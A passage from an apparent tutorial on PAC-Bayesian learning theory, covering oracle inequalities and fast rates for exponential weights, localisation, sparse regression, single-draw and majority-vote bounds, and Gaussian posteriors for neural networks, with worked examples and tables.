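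In favour of the PAC-Bayesian approach, the posterior can learn from every example, whereas the tested predictor must be trained without the test set. Retraining on all the data after the test would produce a new predictor, to which the test result would not apply. Being able to learn from every example matters most when data are scarce, but the table shows that the extra terms are also larger then.

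Choosing among several candidates on the held-out data requires a union bound, while the PAC-Bayesian bound already allows for the choice. This gives the PAC-Bayesian bound the advantage when the learner adjusts a continuous set of weights on the second half and no short list of candidates exists. For a short list, the union bound adds little. Choosing among 100 candidates with 500 test examples and an error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.160, still below the 0.177 in the table.

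Dziugaite and colleagues concede that a learner who wants the tightest certificate should train on most of the data and keep a small part for testing. But they want to explain why SGD generalises, and a held-out test shows only that a network predicts well. A small KL divergence shows that the data not used to choose the prior barely changed the weights, which is a form of stability that limits overfitting.

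A bound with a trained prior only partly explains generalisation. By the chain rule, I(h; S) = I(h; S_1) + I(h; S | S_1), and the bound contains only the second term. When the prior was trained on 70% of the data, the bound explains why training on the other 30% caused little overfitting, but not why the prior itself predicts well. For the prior's performance, the bound relies on the error measured on that 30%, as a held-out test does.

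## How close exponential weights come to the best rule

A held-out test and a PAC-Bayesian bound both give an upper limit on the true risk of the learner's predictor, but they don't show whether another rule in the class would have done better. In Alquier's example, a learner knows with 99% confidence that the risk is at most 0.12. More data might lower that figure, or 0.12 might be the lowest risk that any rule in the class can achieve.

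An oracle inequality bounds the predictor's risk by R(h*) plus a remainder that shrinks as n grows. Here h* is the best rule in the class, which an oracle who knew the data distribution would choose. The learner cannot compute this bound, because R(h*) is unknown, but the remainder shows how fast a method approaches the best rule and helps to set λ.

### The basic oracle inequality

The proof of the basic bound limits the average over samples of an exponential. Applying Jensen's inequality to that average, in place of Markov's, gives a bound on the expected Gibbs risk, with no δ:

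E_S E_{ρ_λ} R(h) ≤ E_S min over ρ of [ E_ρ r(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ] + λ/(8n).

The Gibbs posterior ρ_λ attains the minimum for each sample. A distribution ρ fixed without the sample can only do worse, and for such a ρ the average of E_ρ r(h) over samples is E_ρ R(h). Hence

E_S E_{ρ_λ} R(h) ≤ min over ρ of [ E_ρ R(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ] + λ/(8n).

For M rules with a uniform prior, let ρ put all its weight on h*, so that the KL divergence is ln M. The best λ is then √(8n ln M), and the expected Gibbs risk is at most R(h*) + √(ln M/(2n)). For 100 rules and 1000 examples, λ is 192 and the remainder is 0.048. (Alquier prints a λ with ln M in the denominator, which would give 0.116.)

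A version that holds with probability 1 − δ must also allow for samples on which h* does unusually badly. Splitting δ between the basic bound and Hoeffding's inequality for h* gives a remainder of √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), or 0.107 in the example with δ = 0.05. Alquier's theorem, which compares the Gibbs posterior with every distribution at once, gives 0.129.

Mourtada, Vaškevičius and Zhivotovskiy (2023) point out in *Local Risk Bounds for Statistical Aggregation* that no method that returns a rule from the class, even at random, can improve on the rate √(ln M/n) for every problem. For example, if each label is independently 1 with probability 0.516, and the only rules are "always 1" and "always 0", the wrong rule looks better on about 16% of samples of size 1000. Choosing the wrong rule raises the probability of error by 0.032, so following the majority raises it by about 0.005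 on average. If the gap between the probability of a 1 and 1/2 shrinks like 1/√n, the wrong rule still looks better on about 16% of samples, and the average increase in error also shrinks like 1/√n.

### The Bernstein condition

The two rules in the coin example are hard to compare because their risks are almost equal but their losses differ on every example. In many problems, a rule that is nearly as good as h* also makes nearly the same mistakes. The Bernstein condition expresses this with a constant K such that, for every rule h in the class,

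E[ (ℓ(h) − ℓ(h*))² ] ≤ K ( R(h) − R(h*) ),

where ℓ(h) is the loss of h on a random example. Wang and Yang used an exponential-moment version of this condition for their finite-sample bound. In the coin example the left side is 1 and the excess risk is 0.032, so K is about 32, which is √n.

The simplest favourable case is classification without noise, where h* never errs. With the 0-1 loss, the left side then equals the error rate of h, which is also its excess risk, so K = 1.

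Suppose the labels are noisy, but for every x the more likely label has probability at least 1/2 + τ, and the class contains the rule that always predicts it. Wherever h disagrees with that rule, the squared difference in loss is 1 and the expected difference is at least 2τ. This gives K = 1/(2τ), which is 1.25 if 10% of labels are flipped at random and 10 if 45% are.

This argument works only if the class contains that rule. Suppose there is no label noise, but the class has only two rules, one wrong on 49% of inputs and the other wrong on the remaining 51%. Their losses differ on every example and their risks differ by 0.02, so K = 50.

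For squared loss, with predictions and labels between 0 and 1, the condition holds if the class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. The average th + (1 − t)h* has risk

tR(h) + (1 − t)R(h*) − t(1 − t) E(h − h*)².

This is at least R(h*), because h* is the best rule in the class. Letting t tend to zero gives E(h − h*)² ≤ R(h) − R(h*). The two losses differ by at most 2|h − h*|, so K = 4. Alquier reproduces an argument by Bartlett and colleagues that uses only t = 1/2 and gives K = 8. A finite class with more than one member is not convex, but K = 4 also holds if it contains the regression function, which predicts the mean label for each x.

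### The fast rate

Write Δ(h) for the excess risk R(h) − R(h*). The fast-rate proof applies Bernstein's inequality to the difference in loss between h and h*, instead of applying Hoeffding's inequality to the loss of h. With g(x) = (e^x − 1 − x)/x² as before, this gives

E_S exp( λ[ Δ(h) − (r(h) − r(h*)) ] ) ≤ exp( (λ²/n) g(λ/n) K Δ(h) ).

The exponent on the right is now proportional to Δ(h), so we can move it to the left:

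E_S exp( λ[ (1 − κ)Δ(h) − (r(h) − r(h*)) ] ) ≤ 1, with κ = K(λ/n) g(λ/n).

In the basic proof, the corresponding step left behind the term λ/(8n). Here the only cost is the factor 1 − κ. Averaging over the prior and applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula and Jensen's inequality gives, whenever κ < 1,

E_S E_{ρ_λ} Δ(h) ≤ ( 1/(1 − κ) ) min over ρ of [ E_ρ Δ(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ].

κ depends on λ only through the ratio λ/n, so the learner can set λ to a fixed fraction of n. Alquier sets λ = n/max(2K, 1), which keeps κ below 1/2. For M rules with a uniform prior, the expected excess risk is then at most 2 max(2K, 1) ln(M)/n.

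Minimising exactly over λ gives λ = n ln(1 + 1/K) and the bound

ln M / ( n[ (1 + K) ln(1 + 1/K) − 1 ] ),

which for large K is close to 2K ln M/n, half of Alquier's value. The table gives this bound for 100 rules. Its first three rows assume that the class contains the rule that always predicts the more likely label.

| Problem | K | λ | Excess risk, n = 1,000 | Excess risk, n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
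| No label noise | 1 | 0.69n | 0.012 | 0.00012 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 1.25 | 0.59n | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 45% of labels flipped | 10 | 0.095n | 0.095 | 0.00095 |
| No condition | – | √(8n ln 100) | 0.048 | 0.0048 |

With 45% of labels flipped, the fast-rate bound is better only above about 3,900 examples. If the condition holds only with Δ(h) raised to the power 1/c, for some c ≥ 1, the rate is n^(−c/(2c−1)), which slows from 1/n at c = 1 towards 1/√n as c grows.

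### What a wrong λ costs

If λ is too small, bad rules keep too much weight. Suppose one rule has zero loss on every example and 99 others always have loss ε. If ε = ln 99/λ, the 99 rules together have half the posterior weight, so the excess risk is ln 99/(2λ). With n = 100,000 examples, this is 0.0012 for λ = √(8n ln 100), but only 0.00003 for λ = 0.69n. A λ of order √n therefore keeps the slow 1/√n rate even on this easy problem.

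Choosing λ by minimising a certificate can lead to this mistake. If label noise keeps the mean training error well above zero, the λ that minimises the binary kl bound is roughly proportional to n times the gap between the bound and this error. The gap shrinks like 1/√n, so this λ grows only like √n, even when the Bernstein condition holds.

Too large a λ does less harm in a small finite class. The mean training error of the Gibbs posterior exceeds the smallest training error by at most ln M/λ. The largest gap R(h) − r(h) among M rules averages at most √(ln M/(2n)) over samples. So for every λ, with or without the Bernstein condition,

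E_S E_{ρ_λ} Δ(h) ≤ √(ln M/(2n)) + ln M/λ.

For 100 rules, n = 1000 and λ = 0.69n, this is 0.055, whereas the basic oracle inequality gives 0.093.

In very large classes, the same choice can work very badly, because ln M may be as large as n. Zhu and colleagues' counting argument relied on such a class. A λ of order √n is safe in these classes as long as some good distribution has a moderate KL divergence from the prior.

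### Averaging under squared loss

With a convex loss, the learner can also return the weighted average of the rules' predictions, and the best λ is then different. In the coin example, let w be the posterior weight on "always 1". Drawing a rule has an excess risk of 0.032(1 − w). Under squared loss, the averaged prediction has an excess risk of

0.032(1 − w) − w(1 − w).

The second term is the gain from hedging, and it matters only on samples where the two rules are nearly tied. At λ = n/4, the average beats the better rule by about 0.025 in expectation, by a normal approximation. As λ/n grows, w approaches 0 or 1 on every sample without an exact tie. For odd n, the gain then disappears, leaving the expected loss of 0.005.

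Lecué and Mendelson (2013), in *On the optimality of the aggregate with exponential weights for low temperatures*, proved that this can happen for any λ above some constant multiple of n. With just two functions, the expected excess risk of the average can be of order 1/√n. Whether a smaller multiple of n would always achieve the rate ln M/n remained open until Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, proved that it does. For predictions and labels between 0 and 1 and any λ ≤ n/4, the expected excess risk is at most

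( n/(n + 1) ) ln M/λ.

At λ = n/4 this is 4 ln M/(n + 1), or 0.018 for 100 functions and 1000 examples, with no Bernstein condition.

The proof takes n + 1 examples and leaves out one at a time. Leaving out an example raises the relative weight of the functions that predicted it badly. When λ ≤ n/4, the curvature of the squared loss compensates for this, so the new average's error on the omitted example is at most the functions' mean error on it under the old weights. The sum of these errors over all n + 1 examples is therefore at most the best function's total error plus n ln M/λ. Each average is trained on n examples and tested on the one left out, so taking expectations gives the theorem.

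Høgsgaard and colleagues also show that for some problems the excess risk is at least ¼ min{1, ln(M − 1)/λ}, so λ has to grow in proportion to n. Their guarantee holds in expectation over samples, and Lecué and Mendelson proved that the exponentially weighted average can still have excess risk of order 1/√n on a constant fraction of samples.

### Localisation

In a continuous class, the fast-rate theorem usually gives a remainder of order (ln n)/n. To see where the logarithm comes from, let Δ̄(t) be the mean excess risk under the distribution proportional to π(h) exp(−t R(h)). The area identity for −ln Z, with true risks in place of training errors, gives

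min over ρ of [ E_ρ Δ(h) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ] = (1/λ) ∫₀^λ Δ̄(t) dt.

If Δ̄(t) falls like ν/t, where ν is the real log canonical threshold, the right side is about (ν ln λ)/λ, but Δ̄(λ) is only ν/λ. The logarithm comes from averaging over smaller values of t, where the weights are closer to the prior. Mourtada and colleagues call the average the global complexity and Δ̄(λ) the local complexity. The global complexity suits online prediction, where the forecaster also has to predict in the early rounds, with little data.

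Catoni removed the logarithm by using a distribution-dependent prior in the proof, π*(h) ∝ π(h) exp(−βR(h)), as Lever and colleagues later did for certificates. The learner's Gibbs posterior still uses π. For any ρ,

KL(ρ‖π*) = KL(ρ‖π) + β E_ρ Δ(h) + ln E_π exp(−βΔ(h)).

Putting this into the fast-rate proof gives, as long as κ + β/λ < 1,

(1 − κ − β/λ) E_S E_{ρ_λ} Δ(h) ≤ (1/λ) ∫_β^λ Δ̄(t) dt.

(Alquier prints the condition with −β/λ.) The integral now starts at β instead of zero, but the factor on the left is smaller.

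Catoni's dimension d_π is the largest value of t Δ̄(t) over all t ≥ 0, so Δ̄(t) is at most d_π/t and its integral from λ/4 to λ is at most d_π ln 4. With β = λ/4 and κ ≤ 1/2, the expected excess risk is at most 4 d_π ln 4/λ, or about 5.5 d_π/λ. Alquier uses a looser bound on the integral and gets 12 d_π/λ. Without localisation, the bound is 2 d_π ln(eλ/d_π)/λ. For d_π = 50, K = 1.25, n = 1,000,000 and λ = n/(2K), localisation lowers the bound from 0.0025 to 0.0007.

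The dimension depends on the prior as well as the class. If the prior is standard normal in d dimensions and the excess risk is proportional to the squared distance from θ*, then d_π lies between d/2 and d/2 + ‖θ*‖²/8, so a prior centred far from the best parameter raises d_π. If the prior gives h* positive probability, d_π is at most ln(1/π(h*)). Catoni also defines a version that subtracts a margin η > 0 from Δ̄(t). This version is finite for every class and is at most ln(1/p), where p is the prior probability of the rules whose risk is within η of the lowest.

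For M rules with a uniform prior, the localised bound implies

E_S E_{ρ_λ} Δ(h) ≤ (4/λ) ln Σ_h exp(−λΔ(h)/4).

The sum acts as an effective number of rules. The best rule counts as 1, and a rule with a large excess risk counts as almost 0. Consider a million rules, of which one is the best, nine have an excess risk of 0.001, and the rest have 0.05. The table uses K = 1.25 and λ = n/2.5.

| n | Effective number of rules | Fast-rate bound, 2 ln M/λ | Localised bound |
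|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6,747 | 0.069 | 0.088 |
| 2,000 | 54 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 0.0069 | 0.0015 |
| 100,000 | 1.0004 | 0.0007 | under 0.0001 |

With 1,000 examples, localisation makes the bound worse, because thousands of bad rules still contribute to the sum and the constant has doubled. As the number of examples n grows, the bad rules drop out of the sum first, followed by the nine good ones.

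Lecué and Mendelson proved a similar result for the averaged predictor under the Bernstein condition, with a complexity term determined mainly by the number of nearly optimal functions. The result holds however large λ is, so for a finite class that satisfies the condition, the learner doesn't need to know K to avoid choosing too large a λ. Mourtada and colleagues removed the need for this condition under squared loss by using Q-aggregation, which replaces half of the mean training error in the Gibbs objective with the training error of the averaged predictor. Their bound holds with high probability and has the same kind of sum over rules. Its constants may be too large for practical use, since the theorem sets λ = n/576 for values between −1 and 1.

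### Sparse regression

Exponential weights can also exploit sparsity, where only a few of many candidate variables matter. Dalalyan and Tsybakov (2009), in *Sparse Regression Learning by Aggregation and Langevin Monte-Carlo*, study regression with fixed inputs and labels y_i = f(x_i) + noise. They measure the mean squared distance between the averaged predictor and f at those same inputs. For Gaussian noise with variance σ² and any λ ≤ n/(4σ²), the expected distance is at most

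min over ρ of [ E_ρ ‖f_h − f‖² + KL(ρ‖π)/λ ],

where ‖·‖² is the mean square over the n inputs. The theorem needs neither a Bernstein condition nor bounded functions, but the learner has to know an upper limit on the noise variance.

For linear regression with M variables, they choose a prior under which most coefficients are tiny and a few can be large. Each coefficient θ_j has a density roughly proportional to 1/(τ² + θ_j²)², a rescaled Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. To reach a coefficient vector θ*, the posterior needs a KL divergence of about

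4 Σ_j ln(1 + |θ*_j|/τ),

plus a small constant. Coefficients equal to zero add nothing to the sum. With τ = 0.00003, a coefficient of 1 adds about 41. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation τ, moving the posterior's mean that far would add about 500 million.

If τ² is about 1/(Mn), and s of the M coefficients are non-zero, the remainder is of order (s ln M)/n. For example, with 100,000 variables, 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 1, ten non-zero coefficients each equal to 1, and λ = n/4, the error bound is about 0.17. If the variables are uncorrelated and scaled to a mean square of 1, always predicting zero has an error of 10. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution here, because there are more variables than examples.

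The Lasso, the standard method for such problems, achieves a similar rate only if the correlations between variables satisfy certain restrictions. Dalalyan and Tsybakov's theorem needs no such restrictions, but the learner has to average over a distribution in M dimensions. They approximate the average with Langevin dynamics and prove that the approximation converges as the steps shrink and the running time grows. They do not bound the number of steps required, so they do not guarantee fast computation.

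## One draw, repeated draws, averages and votes

The certificates in earlier sections bound the Gibbs risk, which is the risk of a learner who draws a fresh rule from the posterior for every prediction. Dalalyan and Tsybakov's theorem is instead about a weighted average of rules. The same posterior can also supply a single rule, drawn once and kept, or a majority vote. The error rates of these four predictors can differ widely.

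| Predictor | What it does with a new input | What limits its risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated draws | Draws a fresh rule from ρ and returns its prediction | Any bound on the Gibbs risk |
| One draw | Applies the one rule that the learner drew after training | A single-draw bound, which holds with high probability over the sample and the draw |
| Weighted average | Averages the rules' predictions under ρ | Any bound on the Gibbs risk, if the loss is convex |
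| Weighted majority vote | Returns the label with the most posterior weight | Twice any bound on the Gibbs risk, or a bound on joint errors |

Repeated draws are often impractical. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, give the example of breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer.

### One rule, drawn once

Suppose the posterior puts 90% of its weight on a rule with an error rate of 2% and 10% on a rule with an error rate of 50%. The Gibbs risk is 6.8%, but a learner who draws once has a one in ten chance of keeping the bad rule. Markov's inequality limits the drawn rule's risk to 20 times the Gibbs risk with 95% confidence, which is useless here because that limit is 136% and no error rate can exceed 100%.

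A direct bound does much better. Such bounds go back to Catoni and to Blanchard and Fleuret in 2007, and *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) calls them "disintegrated", in contrast to classical bounds for a fresh draw per input. Rivasplata and colleagues gave a general version in 2020. With the binary kl it reads as follows: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw of h from ρ,

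kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( ln( ρ(h)/π(h) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

The log density ratio at the drawn rule replaces the KL divergence, which is the posterior mean of that log ratio. The proof multiplies exp(n kl(r(h)‖R(h))) by π(h)/ρ(h) and averages over h drawn from ρ. The factor π(h)/ρ(h) turns this into an average over the prior, whose expected value over samples is at most 2√n, as in the proof of the ordinary binary kl bound. Markov's inequality, applied to the sample and the rule together, then gives the bound without the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

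The ordinary bound holds for every posterior at once, but for the single-draw bound the learner must fix in advance the procedure that turns a sample into a posterior. Someone who draws ten rules and keeps the one with the lowest bound has to divide δ by ten. The complexity term also varies from draw to draw. If the prior and posterior are Gaussians with the same variance, the log ratio is normally distributed with mean KL and standard deviation √(2 KL), which is 100 for a KL divergence of 5,000.

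For a Gibbs posterior, the log ratio is −λ r(h) − ln Z. In the example with 100 rules and λ = 100, it is 3.81 for the best rule and 1.81 for each of the nine rules with a training error of 0.12. The single-draw bounds for these rules are 0.150 and 0.168 respectively, and the bound on the Gibbs risk is 0.160.

If we instead use the basic bound with the same λ as in the weights, r(h) cancels, so every draw has the same bound, −(1/λ) ln Z + λ/(8n) + ln(1/δ)/λ, or 0.181. This is also the bound on the Gibbs risk. It holds even for a rule with a training error of 0.50, but the chance of drawing such a rule is about 2 × 10^(−16).

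### Single draws with a chosen complexity measure

In *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, Viallard and colleagues let the user choose any function μ(h), which may depend on the sample, and draw a rule with density proportional to π(h) exp(−μ(h)) under a uniform prior π. The log density ratio contains a normalising constant that is hard to compute, so they draw a second rule h′ from the prior. By Markov's inequality, exp(−μ(h′)) exceeds 2/δ times its prior mean with probability at most δ/2. This gives, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and both draws,

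kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( μ(h′) − μ(h) + ln(8√n/δ²) ) / n.

Setting μ(h) = λ r(h) recovers the Gibbs posterior, with a complexity term of λ(r(h′) − r(h)). A network h′ drawn from a uniform prior has a high training error, so this term grows quickly with λ. Viallard and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that the bound became large as λ increased, unless they trained the prior on half the data.

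They also tried measures based on the size of the weights or their distance from the starting point, but these all gave a bound of 1. When μ came from a second neural network trained to predict the gap between true and empirical risk, the bounds were tight even without a trained prior.

That result needs some caution, because the theorem applies only to a true draw from the chosen distribution. The experiment started from a network already fitted by ordinary training, then ran noisy gradient descent for ten epochs. A run that has not converged can stay near this network even if the chosen distribution gives such networks almost no weight.

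### Averages and convex losses

If the loss is convex in the prediction, then by Jensen's inequality the risk of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the rules' risks under ρ, which is the Gibbs risk. Every upper bound on the Gibbs risk therefore also holds for the risk of the averaged prediction. Under squared loss, the risk of the averaged prediction equals the Gibbs risk minus the variance of the rules' predictions under ρ, averaged over inputs.

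For example, if the labels are 0 and 1 and three equally weighted rules are each wrong on a different third of the inputs, each rule has a risk of 1/3 under squared loss. The average of their predictions is off by 1/3 on every input, so its risk is 1/9.

Because of this gain, the averaged predictor can reach the fast rate where a drawn rule cannot. But for λ = n/4, the bound of 4 ln M/(n + 1) applies only to its mean excess risk over samples, and on some samples its excess risk is much larger.

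In the coin example from the previous section, labels are 1 with probability 0.516, the two rules are "always 1" and "always 0", and n = 1000. About 5% of samples have at least 20 more zeros than ones. On these samples, at λ = n/4, the better rule has less than 0.7% of the weight, and the average has an excess risk of at least 0.025, nine times the guarantee of 0.0028 for the mean.

The mean stays low because hedging makes the excess risk negative on samples where the two rules are nearly tied. The probability of a near-tie is proportional to n/λ. By a normal approximation, the gain from near-ties no longer offsets the loss from other samples once λ exceeds about 1.5n.

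This is the mechanism behind Lecué and Mendelson's low-temperature result from the previous section. They also show that having more functions can make the average perform worse. With about √(n ln n) functions and λ above some multiple of n, the average can put nearly all its weight, with probability close to 1, on a function whose excess risk is at least of order 1/√n.

The failure also occurs with fixed inputs. In an example from *Deviation optimal learning using greedy Q-aggregation* (Dai, Rigollet and Zhang, 2012), the true function is zero and the n labels carry Gaussian noise with variance σ². Each of two candidate functions is zero except at one input. The first equals σ√n at the first input. The second equals σ(1 + √n) at the second input, so its mean squared error is larger by slightly more than 2σ²/√n. These values are so large that the noise at the two inputs often determines which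 function fits the noisy labels better. With probability at least 0.07, the worse function fits them clearly better, and the error of the weighted average exceeds that of the better function by at least σ²/(4√n).

For σ = 1, n = 10,000, four functions and λ = n/4, the miss is at least 0.0025, while the guarantee in expectation is 0.00055. Lowering λ does not always help, because if there are at least 8√n functions, Dai and colleagues can choose them so that the same failure occurs at every λ, with probability at least 0.06. Høgsgaard and colleagues close the corresponding gap for random inputs. They show that where λ is too small for Lecué and Mendelson's argument, there is a class for which the average misses by at least 1/(4√n) on every sample.

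### The link to regret in online learning

Online learning gives another way to obtain the fast rate, and it shows where the high-probability guarantee fails. The regret of a forecaster is its total loss over n rounds minus the total loss of the best single rule. Suppose that exp(−ηℓ) is concave in the prediction for some η > 0. Squared loss satisfies this with η = 1/2 when predictions and labels lie in [0, 1].

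Let Z_i be the prior average of exp(−η × total loss of h over the first i rounds). In round i the forecaster predicts with the exponentially weighted average, and concavity implies that exp(−η × its loss) is at least Z_i/Z_(i−1). Multiplying these inequalities over all n rounds cancels every factor on the right-hand side except Z_n. The forecaster's total loss is therefore at most −(1/η) ln Z_n. For M rules with a uniform prior, this bound is at most the best rule's total loss plus (ln M)/η.

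Here Z_n is the partition function at λ = ηn, so this bound is the earlier one for online forecasters without its λ/(8n) term. For 100 functions under squared loss, the regret is at most 9.2 for any number of rounds.

The progressive mixture rule turns the forecaster into a predictor for new data by averaging the n + 1 weighted averages it produces, one at each stage from no examples to all n. Each of these predictors depends only on earlier examples, so its loss on the next example is an unbiased estimate of its risk. By Jensen's inequality, the expected excess risk of the mixture is at most ln M/(η(n + 1)), or 0.0092 for 100 functions and 1000 examples.

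For a guarantee on a single sample, we also have to bound the difference between the risks and the observed losses. These differences form a martingale difference sequence, and their sum typically fluctuates by an amount of order √n. If B is the largest possible difference between two losses on the same example, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most

ln M/(η(n + 1)) + B √( 2 ln(1/δ)/(n + 1) ).

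With B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.077, eight times the first. Audibert (2007), in *Progressive mixture rules are deviation suboptimal*, showed that no better proof can remove the second term for the progressive mixture.

The longer version, *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule*, gives the construction. It uses two constant predictors and two labels, with one label slightly more likely than the other. The difference between the predictors' total losses is a random walk with a slight drift in favour of the better predictor. Sometimes the walk starts with a run of about ln n steps in favour of the worse predictor and never recovers. The better predictor then has a weight of at most 1/(n + 1) at almost every stage, so averaging over the stages cannot help.

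The probability of this event falls only polynomially in n, and the excess risk when it happens is of order √((ln n)/n). At that probability, a fast-rate bound with the usual ln(1/δ) term would allow excess risk only of order (ln n)/n.

Modified methods do achieve the fast rate with high probability. Dai and colleagues proposed Q-aggregation for this purpose. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) instead modifies the online forecaster, so that the excess risk is of order (regret + γ ln(1/δ))/n, where γ depends on η and on the range of the losses. A simple modification of exponential weights achieves the optimal rate for a finite class.

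### Majority votes

A majority vote needs a different argument, because the 0-1 loss is not convex. For an example (x, y), let W be the posterior weight of the rules that label it wrongly. The mean of W over examples is the Gibbs risk G. The vote can err only if W is at least 1/2, since otherwise the correct label has more than half the weight. By Markov's inequality, W is at least 1/2 with probability at most 2G, so the vote's error is at most twice the Gibbs risk, for any number of classes.

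The factor of two is nearly exact if 51 of 101 equally weighted rules err together on 10% of inputs and no rule errs elsewhere, because the vote's error is then 10% and the Gibbs risk is 5.05%. *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues, 2020) considers the opposite extreme, where each rule errs on a separate part of the input space. With three such rules, as in the example above, the Gibbs risk is 1/3, but the vote never errs because two rules are always right.

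Leblanc and Germain give an exact formula relating the vote's error to G. Let a be the mean of W where the vote is right and b its mean where the vote is wrong. The vote's error is then (G − a)/(b − a), which reaches its worst case of 2G when a = 0 and b = 1/2. The weights alone can sometimes rule out this case. For example, with three equally weighted rules, b is at least 2/3, so the error is at most 1.5G. Using such limits on a and b, they obtain bounds up to twice as tight as those of standard methods, though sometimes with a less accurate vote.

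### Bounds from joint errors

The factor-two bound does not depend on whether the rules err on the same examples. Let J be the probability that two rules, drawn independently from the posterior, both err on a random example. J is the mean of W², so applying Markov's inequality to W² gives a vote error of at most 4J. This bound is tighter than 2G when J is less than half of G. With two classes, J equals G minus half the rate at which two drawn rules disagree, so the bound is tighter only when that rate exceeds G. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so unlabelled data can help.

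The C-bound, which Lacasse and colleagues introduced, also uses the variance of W, which is J − G². If G is below 1/2, the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality limits the vote's error to

(J − G²) / (J − G + 1/4).

Masegosa and colleagues prove that this is never larger than 4J. The table compares the bounds when G and J are known exactly.

| Equally weighted rules | Vote error | 2G | 4J | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
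| 51 of 101 err together on 10% of inputs | 0.10 | 0.101 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| Three rules, each wrong on a different third | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |
| 101 rules with independent errors at rate 0.30 | 0.00001 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Identical rules with error 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The learner has to estimate G and J. A pair of rules is a single draw from ρ × ρ, so the binary kl bound applies to J, with a KL divergence of 2 KL(ρ‖π). The C-bound is harder to use because G and J also appear in its denominator, where small estimation errors can have a large effect. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) describes the C-bound as impractical to estimate and optimise for this reason.

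Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on random forests of 100 equally weighted decision trees. They trained each tree on a random resample of the data and estimated its error on the examples left out of that resample. They estimated J for each pair of trees on the examples left out of both resamples. The results below are averages over 50 runs with δ = 0.05.

| Data set | Vote's test error | Bound from 2G | Bound from 4J | C-bound |
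|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.031 | 0.396 | 0.359 | 0.517 |
| Sensorless | 0.001 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| Splice | 0.030 | 0.454 | 0.437 | above 1 |
| Adult | 0.169 | 0.452 | 0.579 | 0.888 |

On MNIST, the estimates are G = 0.187 and J = 0.077. Putting them straight into the formulas would give 0.373 for 2G, 0.307 for 4J and 0.299 for the C-bound. Allowing for estimation error makes the C-bound the highest of the three instead of the lowest. It also loosens the 4J bound, because a pair of trees shares only about 7,300 left-out images, compared with 20,400 for a single tree. Across all 17 data sets, 4J gave the lowest bound on five and 2G on eleven, and every bound was vacuous on the remaining one.

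None of these bounds is close to the forest's actual error on MNIST. A test on the 14,000 images that Masegosa and colleagues held out would give about 0.035.

Joint errors are more useful for choosing the weights. Minimising a bound on G gives a Gibbs posterior, which put almost all the weight on a few of the best trees. On MNIST this raised the vote's test error from 0.031 to 0.160, even though the bound fell. Minimising the bound on J left the error almost unchanged, at 0.032.

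The best weights for the second bound are still exponential. For fixed λ, and if the learner estimates all the joint errors on the same examples, they satisfy

ρ(h) ∝ π(h) exp( −λ Σ_h′ ρ(h′) j(h, h′) ),

where j(h, h′) is the fraction of examples on which h and h′ both err. A rule thus loses weight for the errors it shares with the rest of the ensemble, while errors that the other rules outvote cost it little. The weights appear on both sides, so the learner has to find them iteratively.

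*Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) describes this bound as still among the tightest for majority votes, and finds that newer bounds based on the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality perform about as well and sometimes better.

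## Computing guarantees for neural networks

A learner with 100 decision trees can compute the Gibbs posterior exactly, because it depends only on the training error of each tree. A neural network's weights vary continuously, so Z and the posterior's mean training error are integrals with one dimension per weight. No formula gives their values, and random draws from the prior would almost never include a network that fits the data.

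Drawing from the Gibbs posterior itself is no easier, and Maurer and colleagues treat that posterior as an idealisation that a learner can only approximate. The learner also cannot compute the KL divergence without Z, since the divergence equals −λ E r − ln Z.

### A Gaussian substitute

PAC-Bayesian bounds hold for every posterior, so the learner can choose one whose KL divergence has a formula. The usual choice gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. If weight j has mean m_j and standard deviation s_j under the prior, and μ_j and σ_j under the posterior, then

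KL(ρ‖π) = ½ Σ_j [ (μ_j − m_j)²/s_j² + σ_j²/s_j² − 1 − ln(σ_j²/s_j²) ].

Moving the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to the KL divergence. Halving the standard deviation of one weight adds 0.32.

These amounts are small, but networks have many weights. On MNIST, a network with two hidden layers of 600 units has about 838,000 weights. Halving every standard deviation would give a KL divergence of 266,000, and with 60,000 images the binary kl bound would be 0.99 even with no training errors. For the bound to be useful, the posterior therefore has to leave most weights almost as noisy as they were under the prior, and the network still has to predict well.

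The prior means m_j are usually the network's random initial weights. This choice is valid because the learner draws these weights before seeing any data, and it helps because the trained weights end up closer to them than to an unrelated point.

### Training on the bound

Gradient descent can adjust all the μ_j and σ_j to lower the bound. At each step the learner draws a standard normal number ε_j for every weight, sets w_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, and computes the loss of the resulting network on a batch of examples. Since w_j is a smooth function of μ_j and σ_j, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both. The learner adds the gradient of the KL term and takes a step.

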